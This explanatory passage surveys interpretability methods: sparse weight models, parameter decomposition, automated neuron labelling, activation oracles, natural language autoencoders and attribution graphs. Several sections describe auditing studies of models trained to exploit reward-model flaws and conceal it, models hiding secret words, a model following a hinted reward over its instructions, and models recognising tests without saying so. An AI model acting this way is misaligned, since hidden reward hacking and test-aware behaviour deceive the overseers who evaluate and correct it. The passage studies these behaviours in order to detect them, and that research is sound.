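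To measure how readable the result is, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when every unit outside it is fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. When the researchers instead fixed only the circuit's units at their averages, performance on the task collapsed.

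One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks an opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The four main units have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might find this circuit without knowing about the task in advance.

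Other circuits are harder to read. The one for counting nested brackets has 283 connections around its six main channels, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without examples of the task. They explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. Some units also did other things elsewhere in the training data.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including the language model Pythia 70M.

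Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that an H100 chip's fastest units multiply. Those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think sparse models can be made more efficient but don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

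With a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### Other readable designs

Weight sparsity is one of several ways to build interpretability into a network. Barez and colleagues also list sparse features, sparse attention, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single number.

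Readability may not require such large sacrifices. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), from Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable models, reports that the company's larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably. Many people would expect the opposite, and it would be very good news if other groups found the same. But a model could represent concepts cleanly and still combine them in ways that are hard to follow, so the result is better evidence about features than about circuits. Cammarata's retrained image classifier also became more readable, through changes that engineers had made for other reasons.

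### Models already in use

Parameter decomposition, unlike training a network to be interpretable, applies directly to the models people already use. The main question is how far it will scale. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. That seems optimistic. VPD used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, but each step takes a lot of compute because it searches for harmful masks and trains a large second transformer to predict importance.

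In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that fully decomposing large models requires "vast compute", which makes it expensive and risky. Their method decomposes only the parts of the model that a chosen set of inputs needs and keeps the rest in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition. In a twelve-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with very little effect on other text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied parameter decomposition to models as large as Qwen3 8B, using 2 billion tokens.

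Gao and colleagues try to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Researchers can then change a readable unit in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense model. When the team switched the unit for quote type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. For a frontier model, they suggest training a bridged model only on an important narrow topic, such as deception. Targeted decomposition involves the same compromise, and both methods require someone to know beforehand what to look for.

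### How these explanations fail

A failed parameter decomposition can still look good if the tests are too easy. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that could predict a closing angle bracket with everything else switched off. But the prediction failed completely when they left some of the other subcomponents on, using masks chosen to harm it. So a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on one test while leaving out much of the computation.

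The full decomposition has a similar weakness. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25.3 after 160 steps. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of about 8, so some combinations of supposedly removable subcomponents strongly affect its output.

Even a correct decomposition shouldn't be expected to be perfectly robust, though. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel out. A search could remove the negative errors and keep the positive ones, which would break the decomposition. To make this harder, the researchers use the same masks for a whole batch of text in their evaluation. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest testing the removals that someone might realistically want to make. This is reasonable for editing a model, but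 less so for auditing one, because unexpected cases matter most in an audit.

A commenter on the VPD announcement worried that the most important circuits, such as those for deception, might be active on a large share of tokens in a deceptive model. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find frequently active circuits, since the two subcomponents for attending to the previous token are active almost all the time. But he expected difficulty if one layer had many circuits that were always active. If two circuits are always used together, the method has no basis for separating them.

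Researchers study a sparse network's actual weights, so no approximation can introduce errors at that stage. They can still misunderstand a circuit, and the best check is to use their explanation to predict a mistake the model will make, then test for it. The circuit for nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and the full sparse model did make this mistake.

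Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, though two models can fail on the same input for different reasons. A more direct test would be to change the bracket count through a bridge and check whether the dense model's answer changes with it.

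## Putting a network's internal content into words

Neurons, SAE latents and weight subcomponents have index numbers but no descriptions, so researchers have to work out what each one does. They usually run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the unit most. A person or a language model then looks for what these passages have in common and proposes a label. Finally, researchers check whether the label predicts the unit's activations on other text.

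### How a bad label can get a good score

Researchers run this check in several ways. In detection, a judge, usually a language model, is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the unit. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the unit will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In generation, a language model writes new passages to fit the label, and researchers count how many of them activate the unit.

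The result depends heavily on which passages go into the test. Suppose that a unit is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of 100,000. It has an activation of 10 on the 150 tokens where "stop" follows "don't", and an activation of 4 on the 850 where "stop" follows something else. The twenty strongest examples all contain "don't stop", so the labeller writes "the word *stop* after *don't*". This label misses 85% of the activations, but most of the tests hardly notice:

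| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Detection, strongest passages against random text | 100% correct |
| Detection, passages from the whole range of activations against an equal number of random ones | 57.5% correct |
| Simulation on the whole sample | correlation of 0.72 |
| Generation | every new passage activates the unit |

The correlation stays high because the strongest activations affect it most. The example adapts one from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, which points out that a model writing test passages might include "don't" but never "won't".

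Random text is also a poor way to detect labels that are too broad, as the Colorado neuron showed. EleutherAI expects this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific, and suggests taking counterexamples from neighbouring latents. Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so the choice of automatic test matters. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open pipeline for labelling latents, with five new ways to score the labels.

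### Early results with neurons

OpenAI made the first large attempt to automate labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The project's most generous count of interpretable neurons was the 1.7% mentioned earlier. *Automated Interpretability*, a summary by the university research group Bau Lab, reports that scores were generally low and fell further in deeper layers. Scores were higher when the test passages mixed the strongest examples with random text, a mixture on which the "don't stop" label also does well.

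*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, and found that even these were far from reliable predictors of when the neurons activate.

These scores depended on the labeller as well as the neurons. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that scores rose when the network used a different activation function. Tigges and colleagues got much better results with Qwen neurons in 2026, but they used a different model and AI agents that could run experiments. So the 1.7% shows what one procedure achieved on one old model and shouldn't be generalized to all neurons.

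In an earlier study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a label can look convincing and still depend on the choice of text. They looked at the sentences from several corpora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. Each corpus on its own would have given a clear label. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

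Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences from another corpus come from a different cluster.

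Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of BERT's final output vector, so their result is weak evidence against interpreting the neurons inside an MLP layer. It still gives strong reason not to trust a label based on top examples from one corpus.

### Asking questions about an activation

An SAE may have hundreds of active latents on a single token. Even if every latent is labeled perfectly, the reader is left with a list of labels, and it isn't obvious what they mean together. Some researchers have instead trained language models to take a whole activation as input and describe it.

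Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. The prompt for an oracle contains a question, such as whether the sentiment of the text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the residual stream h at a placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so that activations from different layers are added at a suitable scale. Training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation.

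The harder tests concerned information that was not in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks of this kind.

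An oracle's correct answer doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model's own processing, because the oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion, and also reports that current oracles give vague answers and hallucinate. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is hard to interpret too, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

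### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training needs questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what a model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using the same idea as an SAE, with an English description in place of the list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both initialized as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

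The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to a smaller error. Neither part can do its job at first, so the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read a passage and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, then train both parts on these guesses as a warm start. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from the style of these guesses.

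The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in activations after the warm start and 60–80% after the full training. Without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction was improving. The objective therefore doesn't produce readable English by itself; the readability comes from the warm start and the penalty.

NLA descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian appeared, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. With an activation oracle, a researcher would have had to think of asking whether the user seemed Russian.

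The main practical test was an audit. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents had revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

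This is a real gain on a difficult task, though most attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the flaws in reward models. When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't improve their results.

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 26% of transcripts on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 4% of internal coding sessions and below 1% of conversations on Anthropic's public website. The comparison with ordinary use is essential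 because a false alarm on just one description in 200 would be enough to flag 22% of transcripts. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic also tended to lower the rate.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate hardly changes during training. In a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details, and those that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check such statements against the text, but they have no similar check for statements about what the model believes or intends.

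Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction can't fill this gap, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to tell one activation from another. For example, a verbalizer might write "the user is Portuguese" for every text about Lisbon and "the user is Norwegian" for every text about Oslo. The reconstructor, trained alongside it, would learn to turn the first sentence into a Lisbon activation and the second into an Oslo one. The reconstruction could be excellent even if none of the users were Portuguese or Norwegian.

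The NLA researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the NLA probably does not rely on a code in the exact wording. However, the sentence about the Portuguese user would pass the same test, since it means the same thing in French.

Changing the model is a better test. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were "penalized", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but point out that the result would be the same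 if the activation held a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a simple leaning towards even numbers. They make a similar objection to the findings on evaluations, because a model that only registered artificial-looking prompts would give the same pattern. The distinction matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, but it affects what the model will do when a real situation looks artificial.

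Descriptions can also become less useful while reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested them during training. Every score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. More training of the same kind won't fix this, because the objective rewards anything that helps to rebuild the activation, including quotations from the text.

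Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones, with a language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. When they did it only for a short period at the end, statements about the text became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became somewhat less sensitive to concepts they had injected. The judge could mark only statements it could check against the text, so the improvement may not extend to statements about the model's reasoning.

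Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions also usually worked better for identifying the age of bloggers and the period of books. These results are hard to dismiss as guesswork. The activations apparently contain information that the model doesn't use when asked directly, though the verbalizer is also a language model and may do some of the inferring.

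Text inversion can't explain all the successes either. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one natural language autoencoder (NLA) to three models that shared a base model but hid different secret words. The NLA gave three different answers even though the text was identical each time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise recovered the secret word for most such models, by describing how a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's.

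An activation oracle is still more convenient for someone with a specific question, and training one takes much less compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU-hours, whereas the reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took about 576 GPU-hours, on somewhat different chips. But an oracle may invent an answer to fit the question. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question shifted oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. An NLA isn't asked a question, so an unexpected theme that recurs in its descriptions is better evidence than a yes from an oracle. It is sensible to use either tool to find a hypothesis and then test it by another method, as the researchers did with the Russian answers.

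### Concepts that have no name

Labels, oracles and NLAs all produce ordinary English. If a network uses a concept that people don't have, these methods can at best give a nearby phrase or a long description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where they seem to agree. A neuron that tracks the sentiment of a review probably doesn't track exactly what people mean by sentiment, and calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to stop looking for the difference.

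In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another controlled their variety. Both made human concepts usable by the model. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, which people could study by using the word in prompts and reading the responses.

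Hewitt and colleagues agree that there may always be a longer description that would do as well as a new word, but they argue that people could hardly discuss buildings if they had to define "house" every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept once someone has grasped it. But a new word doesn't supply that understanding, as they acknowledge, and a researcher can use one successfully in a prompt without knowing what it means.

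The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a chess study that introduced no new words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it evaluated and rejected. For each comparison, they searched the network's activations for a direction with as few nonzero entries as possible along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system improve and it carried information missing from human games.

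The researchers turned these directions into puzzles. In one position, most players would attack the weakened black king at once with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say any such label oversimplifies it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, so if these were divided evenly among the three stages, the gains amount to between one and five more puzzles solved per player. The players may also have simply learned to distrust the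 obvious move, and they failed to learn one of the concepts at all. The study shows that this kind of teaching is feasible, but gives little idea of how well it works.

The chess result may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. According to a magazine article summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists would want to explain a method to their colleagues as well as use it, whereas a grandmaster only has to find the move.

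The opposing view is that new words are rarely needed, because most of the units researchers have found fit ordinary concepts well enough, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Colorado and opening quotation marks. Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to pick up human categories. Even AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, provides some support for this view. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network.

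But researchers mostly publish the units they can describe, and a labeller that has to answer in English will always produce a description, whether or not it fits. Familiar concepts may also be harder to find where they would matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found human concepts in another chess-playing network with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may just have discarded information that the network no longer needs.

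For language models, ordinary words seem the right place to start. Researchers can find where these words fall short by collecting the cases in which a unit's activation differs from what its best label predicts, and checking whether those cases have anything in common. If the cases form a pattern that also changes the model's output, the unit represents something the label leaves out, and it might be worth giving that a new name.

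## Tracing how the parts work together

Even perfect labels wouldn't show which units affect which others, or which of those effects matter for a particular behaviour. Two units can be active together without either affecting the other, so finding a circuit takes interventions as well as observation.

### Patching one activation at a time

The earlier example of activation patching used two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different answers: "the capital of Italy is" (the clean prompt) and "the capital of France is" (the altered one). The researcher measures how far the clean prompt's answer leads, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Suppose that this lead is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the altered run. The researcher runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last word,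 with its value from the clean run. If "Rome" now leads by 2.0, the patch has restored 75% of the difference:

recovery = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

Repeating this for every head and MLP layer shows where the difference between Italy and France matters. The scores don't have to add up to 100%, because if one layer passes the information to another, patching either may restore most of the answer.

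The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose two heads each supply enough information to produce "Rome". Copying either head's clean activation into the altered run restores the answer, but copying either head's altered activation into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, copying one clean activation doesn't restore the answer, but copying one altered activation disrupts it, so both tests are worth running.

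Path patching, a variant of activation patching, changes only what one unit sends to another, so it can test a single connection. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, calls activation patching the "gold standard" for attributing causes, but lists the amount of computation it requires as a limitation. Path patching has the further problem that a deep network has an enormous number of paths.

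### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch needs its own run of the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied language models with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Patching every neuron on 1,000 prompts would take at least 229 million runs. Attribution patching avoids most of this work with an estimate:

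estimated effect = (clean activation − altered activation) × gradient

The gradient is how much the lead changes per small change in the activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every unit.

The estimate is accurate only if this rate stays roughly the same over the whole change. Suppose a patch raises the input of a ReLU from −1 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients, the method mentioned earlier for ranking neurons, averages the gradient at several points along the way. At −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average, 0.75, times the change of 4 gives the correct effect, 3.

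Different approximations can produce quite different circuits. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with RelP, the faster method that had worked well for neurons. They measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A unit that scores highly under either method therefore still needs to be tested with a real patch.

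### Building an attribution graph

Patching finds important units, but it doesn't give a readable account of the steps between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, presents a method meant to give such an account for a single prompt. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders described earlier, it imitates MLP layers with a sparse list of latents, which the paper calls features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

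Replacing the MLP layers' outputs with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. That rate is impressive for a model made of sparse features, but too low for the replacement to explain what the original did on a particular prompt.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the exact error that the transcoder made there. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning the proportions in which each head collects from earlier positions, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The outputs now match the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

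input to feature t = Σₛ (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph. The weight of the edge from s to t adds up the contributions of every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, because the method cannot explain what caused them.

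Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature provides 60% of an output's input, and "Texas" provides half of that feature's input, then "Texas" has an influence of 0.3 on the output along this path. Adding up all the paths gives its total influence. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that play similar roles.

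### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised an association between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both mechanisms in the attribution graph. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to promote "Austin", and another runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

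The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". In the most convincing test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which should not have happened if it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

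Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the graph. The more informative tests measure effects further along the graph and the change in the model's answer. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

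Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but they don't show how much of the model works this way. Researchers outside Anthropic also use the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a collection of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, and Arora and colleagues investigated the same kind of question using neurons.

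### Why the model attends where it does

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out why a head takes information from one position instead of another. The omission is easy to spot because the graph links a word in the prompt directly to the same word in the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed a strong edge from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt without showing how the model identified B as correct.

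Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. A head compares queries with keys by multiplying them, so if each position's activation is a sum of features, the comparison splits into pairs:

attention score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's matrices. The full sum also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

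In the example, one set of heads first copies the fact that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of those heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features. Moving these features to a different option changed the model's answer.

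The method has two drawbacks. It uses SAEs on the residual stream, so interactions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. It also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention to one position depends on the scores of all the others. A position may get the most attention because the other scores are all low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

Heads can also look simpler on one task than they are. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads on a wide range of text. One head from the line-break study, which helps to compute the line width, also links the pieces of long words and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The researchers could recognise these three jobs in most examples, but their analysis gave no hint that, for years, the head attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986, which they discovered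 by trying every year.

Another head seems to attend to the item that doesn't belong with the others. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one did not. The head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", because an earlier head had written Zambia features at that position. The word itself was irrelevant. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. They don't think they have a full account of this head.

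Other researchers want better units for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head matches queries with keys into small, readable parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with sparse units, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, can now draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that contain both sparse attention units and transcoder units.

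Another option is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applied extra training to GPT-2 to make its attention sparse. It reports that, on ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention-based effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. These circuits belong to the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

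### Errors that add up

When a transcoder fails on a prompt, error nodes dominate the graph, which is a serious weakness for safety work. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A graph with few error nodes can still be wrong, since the transcoder may compute the right activations differently from the original model. To measure this, the researchers ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. They found a fairly good correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity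 of about 0.8) but became less similar over the following layers. Larger dictionaries made the errors in the size of these changes worse, so a bigger transcoder of the same kind probably won't fix the problem.

A more readable graph sometimes leaves out a real step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers.

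Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default. Recognising a familiar name suppresses them, which a graph of active features can't show. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including any feature that was active in either.

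### Backup components

Ablation can make an important unit look unimportant if other units compensate for its loss. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's lead, but when a researcher switches it off, later heads add 1.5 more than usual. The lead then falls by only 0.5. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) found attention heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence. When these heads were switched off, other heads that had previously done little copied the name instead. Unlike the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", which simply duplicate one another, these backup heads change what they do when the original heads are switched off.

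Researchers can detect the repair by freezing the later units at their normal activations. In the numerical example, the lead would then fall by the full 2.0, which is 1.5 more than without freezing. That difference measures how much the other heads compensated. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of self-repair in the "Aunt Sally" case. They had to change between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it from answering "Sally", but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect self-repair but have not studied it in detail.

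Some of the compensation may be just a side effect of rescaling, because removing a large contribution makes the residual stream smaller and the rescaling step at the next layer then enlarges everything that remains. Whatever the cause, the frozen result measures what a head contributes when the model runs undisturbed, while the normal result measures the effect of removing the head. A person who wants to disable a behaviour needs the normal result.

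### From one prompt to many

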